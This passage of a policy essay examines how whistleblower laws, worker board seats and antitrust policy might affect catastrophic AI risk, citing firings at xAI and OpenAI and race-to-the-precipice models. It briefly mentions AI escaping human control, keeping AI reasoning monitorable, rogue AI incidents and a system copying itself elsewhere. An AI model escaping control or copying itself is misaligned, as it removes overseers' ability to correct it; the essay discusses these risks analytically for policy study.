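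The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, prohibits silencing agreements under Rule 21F-17. Imposing one is a violation even if nobody ever tries to speak. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would need an agency willing to review companies' employment contracts.

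Grassley's bill also leaves out unpaid outsiders, because it defines an employer as someone who pays for work. It would not protect an academic who tests a model without pay and loses her account after finding something embarrassing.

Equity is harder to protect. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year, holds $2 million in vested shares and spends six months out of work after her company fires her. Double back pay would give her $400,000 plus interest. If the company also found a way to cancel her shares, she would still be $1.6 million worse off than if she had kept quiet, even before counting her lost salary. A court might award her the value of the shares, but Sayidali and colleagues find the bills unclear on this. They propose adding one sentence stating that taking back equity is retaliation.

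### The dismissals at xAI and OpenAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who helped build xAI's chatbot Grok, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026. He says that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety measures Kim wanted and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give company leaders a presentation on safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

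Because Kim left before SB 53 took effect, his complaint falls under the older law, which requires employees to connect their safety fears to illegal acts. He says xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, in ways ranging from discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, adds that he cites rules on consumer protection, the internet, and weapons and explosives. A court may find some of these connections too remote.

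OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by CNN (2026). KFGO reports that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Her objections would not have met SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, whatever OpenAI's reason for firing her.

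The dispute in the fall of 2026 was more closely related to catastrophic risk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had breached its trust by breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and gave few further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

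The researchers say they stayed within their jobs. Korbak had been a contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made accessible to her, and reported this within minutes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) sets out their case. Koch runs an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral, but he notes that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside evaluator.

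Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell which side is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason, since even a well-meaning employee can share too much. But the company holds most of the evidence, and its vague explanation leaves other employees unsure what they may say to an evaluator.

Even if the researchers' account is accurate, neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would clearly protect them for what they told METR. Both cover reports to government and to certain people inside the company, but METR is a private nonprofit. The 2024 letter called for a channel to an independent organization, but lawmakers left it out. This is a serious omission now that so much oversight depends on outside evaluators. A law that gives auditors access to staff should also forbid companies from punishing them for answering auditors' questions.

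Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill would help employees in disputes about why they were fired. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The company could still meet that test by showing a real breach of policy, but probably not with a vague statement about trust.

### Do protections or rewards produce useful reports?

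The best evidence comes from financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the health care cases but only 14% of those in other industries. Health care whistleblowers can often sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The industries differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

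Rewards may also prevent fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties over $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already covered by similar state laws. They estimated that the new rewards cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22%.

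None of the AI laws or bills in the table offers a reward, and copying the SEC's formula would not work well. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. If an employee warned of a legal but dangerous experiment, there would be no penalty to share. A fund that replaced a whistleblower's lost pay and shares would work better for AI.

Financial rewards may matter less to people who already feel strongly about the danger. In *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel presented over 2,000 employees with hypothetical cases of misconduct and found that rewards did little, or could even backfire, where people felt a moral duty to report. Many AI safety researchers probably feel such a duty, so they may need protection for their jobs and shares more than a reward.

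Aviation is a closer comparison, because pilots report hazards as well as crimes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The system has received over two million reports, which shows that many people will report dangerous mistakes when it is safe to do so. The total doesn't show how many crashes the reports prevented. It is also much easier to identify a researcher on a team of six than a pilot among thousands.

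### Leaks, false alarms and guarded meetings

An employee who speaks publicly could reveal the same dangerous details that a published safety report should leave out. Grassley's bill limits this danger by protecting reports to officials and colleagues rather than posts on the internet. A confidential channel also makes it easier to tell a whistleblower from a leaker, because a whistleblower can use it to report safely without going public.

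Federal trade secret law shields people who confidentially give secrets to the government, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer reporting a danger that breaks no law might therefore have to leave out the evidence that would convince an official. The AI bills would be more useful if they extended this immunity to reports of danger. Congress would also need to say who may receive the most sensitive material, because sending details of a bioweapon test to every congressional office would be reckless.

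Some reports will be wrong. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than 14,000 of them from just two people, and gave awards to 47 people. An AI agency would need staff who could quickly set aside weak reports without missing a serious one.

The cost of a false alarm depends on what a report triggers. Suppose an agency gets 200 reports a year, spends $50,000 investigating each one, and finds a serious danger in four. The investigations would cost $10 million a year, or $2.5 million for each danger found. If every report instead delayed a release for three months at a cost of $300 million, the 196 false alarms would cost almost $59 billion. A report should therefore lead to an investigation, and only a confirmed danger should delay a release.

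Protection could also make companies more secretive internally. Managers who fear a report may invite fewer people to meetings or stop writing down their doubts, so the engineers who could fix a problem might not hear of it. OpenAI said after the October dispute that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". The fired researchers, however, feared that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

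Research on internal hotlines suggests that more reports are often a healthy sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Good management may cause both the higher reporting and the better outcomes, so the hotlines may not explain all of the difference.

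SB 53 requires large developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and to keep whoever uses it informed about the investigation. The channel may solve some problems before anyone calls the government, but it is not enough on its own, because the people who run it answer to the company whose decision the employee is questioning.

### Why the idea has friends on both sides

Whistleblower protection makes it harder for employers to pay or frighten staff into silence, which limits corporate power, and it can bring a warning of catastrophe while there is still time to act. People worried about either problem can support it without accepting the other group's view of AI, and the government does not have to decide in advance which models are dangerous. Protection does less for safety if the official who receives the warning can't delay a release, as in California.

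Grassley's bill had six original sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from telling the government, including Congress, about problems. Either party can support that argument. The clause on stolen technology also gives legislators worried about foreign spies a reason to vote for the bill. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee chair in support, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

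The two camps might disagree more about disclosures to the public. A campaigner against corporate power may want employees to talk to journalists and voters, while someone worried about engineered pandemics may prefer a confidential call to an official. Grassley's bill protects only the confidential call, which mostly avoids the question. Public warnings can influence politicians too. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that American lawmakers called for new AI rules in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher went public with fears about AI escaping human control. The bill would not have stopped Anthropic from firing him for speaking publicly.

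## Would worker seats on company boards make AI developers more cautious?

Codetermination gives employees a legal right to elect some of the company's board members, and often works councils as well. An engineer worried about a launch could then raise her concerns with a director who votes on board decisions, without having to disclose the details outside the company. Whistleblower laws protect employees who take a warning to the government, but don't give them a say in what the company does next.

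### How Germany does it

A large German company has two boards. An executive board runs the business, and a supervisory board appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. Workers elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half of it in larger ones, according to Jäger and Schoefer's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026).

Workers with half the board seats would still have less power than shareholders. Shareholders choose the chair, who casts the deciding vote in a tie, as Ferreras (2025) notes in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*. On a board of twelve, six worker directors would need the support of one shareholder director to win a vote. If workers held only a third of the seats, their four directors would need the support of three.

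German employees can also elect a works council in any workplace with at least five staff, and about 40% of workers have one. The council shares decisions on working hours, leave schedules, monitoring and dismissal procedures. Since 2021, works councils have been able to consult an outside expert when management wants to introduce AI. But their powers mostly concern how people work, rather than what the company sells.

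### Little effect on wages or control

Companies with worker directors tend to be larger and older than others, so a simple comparison is weak evidence of the directors' effect. *Labor in the Boardroom*, by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, instead compares German stock corporations formed shortly before and after August 10, 1994, when a reform changed the rules. Those formed earlier had to keep giving workers a third of board seats, while those formed later did not have to unless they grew past 500 employees. The paper also checks the results against limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed.

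Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. The data rule out a wage increase of more than about 4%, whereas studies of American unions typically find a wage premium of 10 to 20%. Nor did workers get a larger share of revenue. Companies with worker directors used slightly more capital, if anything, although the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that workers with this sort of power would consume the company's assets and scare off investors.

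In 1991, Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jäger, Schoefer and Jarkko Harju found small wage gains, larger productivity gains and no harm to investment or company survival. Finnish companies negotiate the form of representation with their staff, which often means sharing information with workers rather than giving them votes. A broader comparison of ten major reforms in 14 European democracies found no significant effect on wage or productivity growth, though its estimates are much less precise than the Finnish ones.

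These results should reassure investors more than critics of corporate power. Jäger and Schoefer suggest that codetermination changes so little partly because shareholders can nearly always outvote the workers. The German study tested only the rule that gives workers a third of the seats, so it is weaker evidence about companies where they hold half. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining think their wage findings may apply outside Germany, but none of this research measures catastrophic risk.

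### Coal mines and diesel cars

Some evidence suggests that organized workers make their own jobs safer. Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) found that unionized underground coal mines in the United States had fewer traumatic injuries and deaths than nonunion mines between 1993 and 2010. But those miners were protecting themselves, and a commenter on the forum post *Unions for AI safety?* points out that workers commonly act on dangers to themselves and much less often on harms to others, such as pollution. An AI catastrophe could kill a developer's staff too, but they would bear only a tiny part of the damage.

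Volkswagen is a discouraging example, though one company can't settle the question. Workers' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board, but this didn't stop a fraud against outsiders. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, which American regulators exposed in 2015. Board seats also didn't keep a workers' leader independent of management. In an earlier scandal, a German court jailed the former head of Volkswagen's works council in 2008, after managers had secretly paid him large bonuses.

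### Why AI might be different

Ferreras, a sociologist, argues that AI changes too quickly for governments to regulate it well from outside, and that protecting whistleblowers is not enough. Because staff learn of dangers first, she would give workers at AI companies their own elected chamber beside the shareholders' board. The company's main strategic decisions would need a majority in both chambers, and the two would jointly choose the top managers. Workers would have far more power than under the German system, because they could block a decision without any shareholder's support.

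The best AI researchers already have influence because companies struggle to replace them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his reversal to this kind of employee influence. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

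Staff at the leading labs seem more open to regulation than some of their bosses. Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI workers' political donations favored Anthropic's side over their own executives'. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. But Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they considered inevitable, so the researchers may deserve only part of the credit for the executives' change in position.

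Informal influence can also disappear quickly. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and Google abandoned the contract. When Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, more than 600 employees signed a protest letter but did not get the same result. Current and former staff blame layoffs and cost-cutting for their weaker position (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A board seat would give workers a vote even when the company could safely ignore a petition.

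### The OpenAI revolt

Staff at OpenAI have used their power to defend a chief executive against his board. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman soon returned, and most of those directors left.

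OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that they were selling shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and that the buyers had not yet paid. It also reported that a venture capital firm had apparently helped draft the letter.

The staff had other reasons to object, since the board had explained very little and the company seemed about to collapse. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candor, not of releasing a dangerous model, so signing the letter did not mean supporting recklessness. Still, the board was supposed to be able to overrule the company's commercial interests, and employees and investors together made that impossible.

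German rules might have prevented Altman's dismissal. With 770 employees, OpenAI would have been in the range where workers elect a third of the board. Four of its six directors voted to dismiss him. If the board had also included three staff directors, and they had backed Altman as their colleagues later did, they would have formed a 5–4 majority with him and Brockman for keeping him. Under Ferreras's plan, the workers' chamber could have blocked the dismissal alone if dismissals needed the approval of both chambers.

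A venture capitalist writing for Brookings cites the revolt as evidence that researchers hold more power in AI than chief executives do. That may be right, but the researchers used their power to restore a chief executive, and they could also use it to support a risky launch.

### Directors who own shares

Most of the German workers in these studies lived mainly on their wages, but an AI researcher may have much more at stake in her shares. Suppose she earns $400,000 a year and owns $4 million of her company's stock. If a three-month safety delay lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose $200,000, or half a year's salary, while a receptionist with $20,000 of stock would lose $1,000.

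The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which encourages frontier developers to adopt codetermination, warns that employees may not act in the public interest when a few of them stand to make a great deal of money. Yet it also praises Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees a class of stock with ten times the usual votes. Voting stock gives the most votes to the employees who own the most shares, and they would also lose the most from a delay. One vote per employee would be better, especially if support staff could vote too.

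A law could also bar worker directors from owning shares in the company and require the company to pay them in cash instead. This would help only partly, because they would still have to win elections among colleagues who owned shares. Money is also not the only difficulty. A reply to the forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* says it is not obvious that workers care as much about safety as managers do.

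### What lab staff are asking for

Few lab employees have publicly asked for board seats. The most advanced campaign for a formal say is at Google DeepMind's London office, where employees asked Google in May 2026 to recognize two unions. They want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, set up an independent ethics body and give staff the right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan they hoped staff could regain leverage through a seat in ethics or deployment reviews, "or even on the Alphabet board", but this was not a union demand.

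Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). On November 12, the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that employees expected to vote soon and puts the number the unions would represent at 1,200.

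Winning the ballot might not give DeepMind staff a say over which projects they work on. DeepMind argues that they can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over projects. British law partly supports this argument, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to discuss more. The union could still organize a protest or help members who refuse a task, but Google might not have to bargain over a dangerous model.

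The DeepMind campaign is also mainly about military use, which only partly overlaps with catastrophic risk. One organizer told Steinhorn that American lab workers worry more about existential risk. The organizer also said that some workers at Anthropic were interested in organizing, partly over corporate governance that would centralize power. Other campaigns have little to do with safety. In July, 4,500 Google workers petitioned for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

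Most proposals for worker directors cover companies in general. Two American bills, the Reward Work Act and the Accountable Capitalism Act, would let employees elect part of the board (Strine, Kovvali and Williams, 2025). Neither has become law. In Spain, a committee set up by the government proposed giving workers a third of the seats at companies with 50 to 1,000 employees and half at larger ones (International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, *Towards a Right to Shape AI*, 2026).

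A recent appointment and a recent proposal would both add board members whom staff do not choose. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former employee, to its board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Gadget Review's *Bernie Sanders Wants You to Own Half of OpenAI* reports that Senator Sanders has proposed transferring half the stock of the biggest AI companies to a public fund, which would receive votes and board seats. An appointed expert may understand the risks better than an engineer elected by staff, but the people who appointed the expert may also be able to replace them.

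### Which workers?

A worker seat on an AI company's board would probably go to someone its direct employees chose, which would leave out many people who work for the company. According to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026), about 14,000 security officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorized a strike in September 2026, but staffing agencies employ them.

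The same is true of many data workers, who label examples and rate answers to train models, often through contractors in poorer countries. The Spanish committee would make companies identify these workers and move toward including them in the representation structure. Data workers could then outnumber researchers. If a developer had 4,000 employees and 20,000 contracted data workers, each with one vote, the data workers could choose every worker director. They might reasonably put pay and exposure to disturbing material ahead of tests for biological weapons. This would still check corporate power, even if it did little to prevent a catastrophe.

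People whose jobs AI replaces usually work for the developer's customers, so they would have no vote at the developer. The Spanish committee would instead let works councils veto the introduction of AI in their own workplaces. Such vetoes could slow the developer's sales, but it could keep training more powerful models.

The committee also wants worker directors to have close links to national unions, so that they look beyond the interests of their own company. This might offset the influence of employee shares. But unions don't all want AI to slow down. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many American unions see reasons to support the industry despite the predicted job losses.

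### When AI does the research

DeepMind's organizers want to unionize before the company can claim that AI could replace its researchers too. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) argues that AI has already weakened tech workers generally. This is consistent with the enormous pay of a few elite researchers, because a company can need fewer ordinary engineers and still be desperate to keep its best scientists.

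Automation would make a strike less effective. If AI systems could do 20% of a lab's research without its staff, the lab would lose 80% of a month's progress in a month-long strike. If they could do 90%, it would lose only 10%. The remaining researchers might still know about dangers that outsiders had missed, but they could no longer stop the project by refusing to work.

A worker director's vote would count the same even if the company could easily replace the people who elected her, but German-style rules base workers' share of the seats on the number of employees. If automation let a lab shrink from 2,100 employees to 1,900, that share would fall from half to a third, and below 500 employees workers could lose their seats altogether, even if the lab were training more dangerous models than ever. A law for frontier developers could avoid this by basing the number of worker seats on revenue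 or compute, but a handful of remaining employees, perhaps all with large shareholdings, might then elect half the board.

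## Would more competition among AI companies raise or lower the danger?

Antitrust law restrains a company from outside, unlike board seats and whistleblower laws, which work from inside. It stops the company from buying its rivals, locking in its customers or withholding what its competitors need. Supporters expect this to make AI safer as well as cheaper, while others fear that developers with more rivals will spend less time on testing.

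### The antitrust tools

Merger review lets a competition authority block a takeover that would weaken competition. AI companies often choose deals that are harder to review, in which the buyer takes a minority stake, licenses the technology or hires the key staff. In 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, according to the law firm WSGR, which represented Scale AI. Cloud companies also invest in AI labs that rent computing power from them. An authority could forbid such a partnership, or allow it only if the lab stays free to rent computing power elsewhere.

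Access duties require a dominant company to supply its competitors on fair terms. Interoperability duties require it to make its products work with competitors' products, so customers can switch without rebuilding their systems.

Structural separation goes furthest because it prohibits a company from owning several stages of the same supply chain. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that lawmakers could keep cloud companies out of the market for AI models, make the biggest technology companies sell their cloud businesses, or bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. The institute also wants rules that prevent the big cloud companies from favoring their own products, so that enforcers can act before harm occurs.

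### What the authorities have done

As of January 2026, no American, European or British authority had challenged an AI partnership, according to the law firm WSGR. A Federal Trade Commission staff report (FTC 2025) examined the biggest cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, dissented from the section on the partnerships' possible consequences. Most European agencies lacked the power to review these deals, because the investors' stakes were too small or the start-ups fell below the size thresholds. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has wider powers and moved quickly in 2024, but it became less active after the government replaced its head and told it to support growth.

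Authorities have done more about how dominant companies behave. In September 2025, a US judge declined to break up Google over its search monopoly but ordered it to share data with competitors, including generative AI companies. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority prohibited WhatsApp terms that allegedly shut out chatbots competing with Meta's, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. The Commission is also investigating whether Google unfairly used publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI.

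In October 2026, the CMA raised concerns that Microsoft makes it too hard for business customers to switch (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA may give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set rules for the company's conduct (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft set for further crackdown from UK competition watchdog*).

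Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC also began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the fall of 2026, but over possible harm to consumers. The agency then demanded records about safety incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. Because the FTC enforces both consumer and antitrust law, it could learn a good deal by asking how rivalry affects testing.

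### Why competition might make AI safer

If Tim Wu is right that concentrated industries capture their regulators, more competition could protect safety rules from lobbying, though smaller companies can still lobby together through a trade association. Competition also gives a government other companies to buy from, which leaves it freer to regulate any one of them.

Competition can also limit the damage from a single flaw, but only if the suppliers' systems differ. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci note in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that developers increasingly use the same methods and build on the same few models.

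Whether having many models is safer also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that each model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If every hospital uses the same model, there is a 1% chance that they all lose it together. If they split evenly among ten independent models, the chance of at least one failure rises to almost 10%, but each failure affects only a tenth of the hospitals. For outages, that is an improvement. But some failures, such as help with an engineered pandemic, could do worldwide damage whichever model they started in, so having ten models would make that damage almost ten times as likely without making it any smaller.

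Customers who can switch easily could leave a reckless supplier, but many cannot. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey in which American technology leaders said they choose Microsoft's Azure cloud mainly to avoid fees. Customers also need to know how risky each product is, according to the Civitas Institute, which thinks that independent research and laws such as SB 53 are improving what they know.

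But customers mostly pay to protect themselves. A bank will leave a developer whose model leaks the bank's data, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists. Trout expects fierce competition to make developers invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that they neglect research on catastrophes. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that users may demand more safety or less, depending on how developers make their money.

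Separating labs from cloud companies might remove one source of pressure to release models early. A cloud company that has invested in a lab can profit from a release twice, as a shareholder and as the owner of the computers that run the model. Its contracts can also restrict the lab. WSGR reports that OpenAI's bid for Windsurf, a coding start-up, collapsed in 2025 over concerns that Microsoft would get access to Windsurf's technology through its investment agreements with OpenAI. The case shows that an investor's rights can stop a deal, but it isn't evidence that an investor has forced a lab to release anything. Independence can also create pressure, because a lab without a rich parent company has to keep impressing investors, while Google can pay for DeepMind's research from its advertising profits.

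### The race to the precipice

The best-known formal argument that competition is dangerous comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's skill, a random number between 0 and µ. A larger µ means that the race depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.
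- s is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity. At 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

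Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. Both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, because the winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, so the team gains 0.005. But in the 50% of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team wants to change.

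With five teams, the gain from cutting safety is the same, but each team has only a 20% chance of winning, so the expected loss falls to 0.002. The teams therefore keep cutting until s reaches 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. In general, each team chooses s = µ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know more. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

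| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row, and less enmity makes it less likely. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's skill. When every team's skill is public and enmity (e) is 1, the leader limits its precautions to the level at which it would still beat a runner-up that takes none. If its lead in skill is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3.

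Extra teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. In this case only unskilled teams take risks, and they are less likely to win when they have more rivals. Outside such special cases, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which is roughly the opposite of what a merger authority does.

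### Which assumptions matter

This model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that only one team can win, and that nobody can sue, regulate or refuse to buy from a careless team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), however, a team that ignores safety bears the risk itself. Strict liability would make the real world a little more like the 2019 model, at least for disasters small enough for a company to pay for.

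The teams also choose their safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time in response to each other. Both can hold back out of self-interest if the danger is high enough, but they race if it is low. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company could build a large lead before its rival noticed.

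This reverses what Armstrong and colleagues found about knowledge of rivals' progress. Teams that cannot react to one another use such knowledge mainly to judge how much safety they can maintain without falling behind, but teams that can react can also use it to detect a rival that stops cooperating. AI companies release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that teams can react seems more realistic.

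*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would harm the winner and the loser equally, so a larger one gives neither player a reason to let the other win.

### More labs, or a bigger prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the share of compute that AI labs devote to making AI more capable. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, but finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

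Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model to match it, so these numbers are not forecasts. The calculation also assumes that an extra lab adds danger only by making every lab hurry. When Gan let each lab add danger of its own, the total risk still rose with the number of labs, though the labs did not always race harder.

The advantage of being first matters as much as the number of labs. In the main scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by 2.5. If the lead multiplied them by only about 1.6, the chance of catastrophe with three labs would fall from 75% to 49%, slightly below the figure for two labs with the larger advantage. Making it easier for customers to switch to a later model could reduce the advantage of being first, so some kinds of competition policy might slow the race.

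Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every lab published its discoveries immediately, since nobody could get ahead. But the model covers only the danger of AI escaping control, not what terrorists might do with the published discoveries, and it leaves out foreign rivals.

Choi and colleagues model two companies that choose whether to release a product now or test it first. They also find that a premature release is more likely when being first brings a larger advantage, and when the companies have similar technology. Choi and colleagues suggest supporting open models, which would give customers cheaper alternatives, and giving academics more compute so that they can try different methods.

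They also find that competition can have the opposite effect, with each company waiting for the other to go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This finding assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. A company may be able to do that with a faulty chatbot, but not with a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how companies divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt the companies whether or not they joined the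 race, so they may as well try to win.

Below that number, giving each company more resources brings powerful AI sooner but can also make it safer, because the company can invest more in both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This might reduce catastrophic risk, but it would give a few companies public money and protection from rivals.

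### Has competition shortened safety testing?

Most of the evidence from AI companies is anecdotal. Trout cites a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Several safety researchers who left leading labs in 2024 complained that commercial deadlines took priority over safety, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. These accounts suggest that deadlines reduce testing, but a monopolist with impatient investors might set similar deadlines.

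It is also hard to tell how much competition has improved safety. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and Trout notes that spending on safety is difficult to separate from spending on quality.

Nuclear power offers some evidence that competition need not make a dangerous technology less safe. After states deregulated electricity, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that charged market prices for power. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has a commercial reason to prevent faults, and federal inspectors were also watching. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because these companies were running existing reactors rather than racing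 to build a new kind first.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests and found that testing stations with more local competitors passed more cars. Drivers wanted lenient tests, and the pollution harmed other people. AI developers that compete for auditing contracts or customers could face similar demands for leniency.

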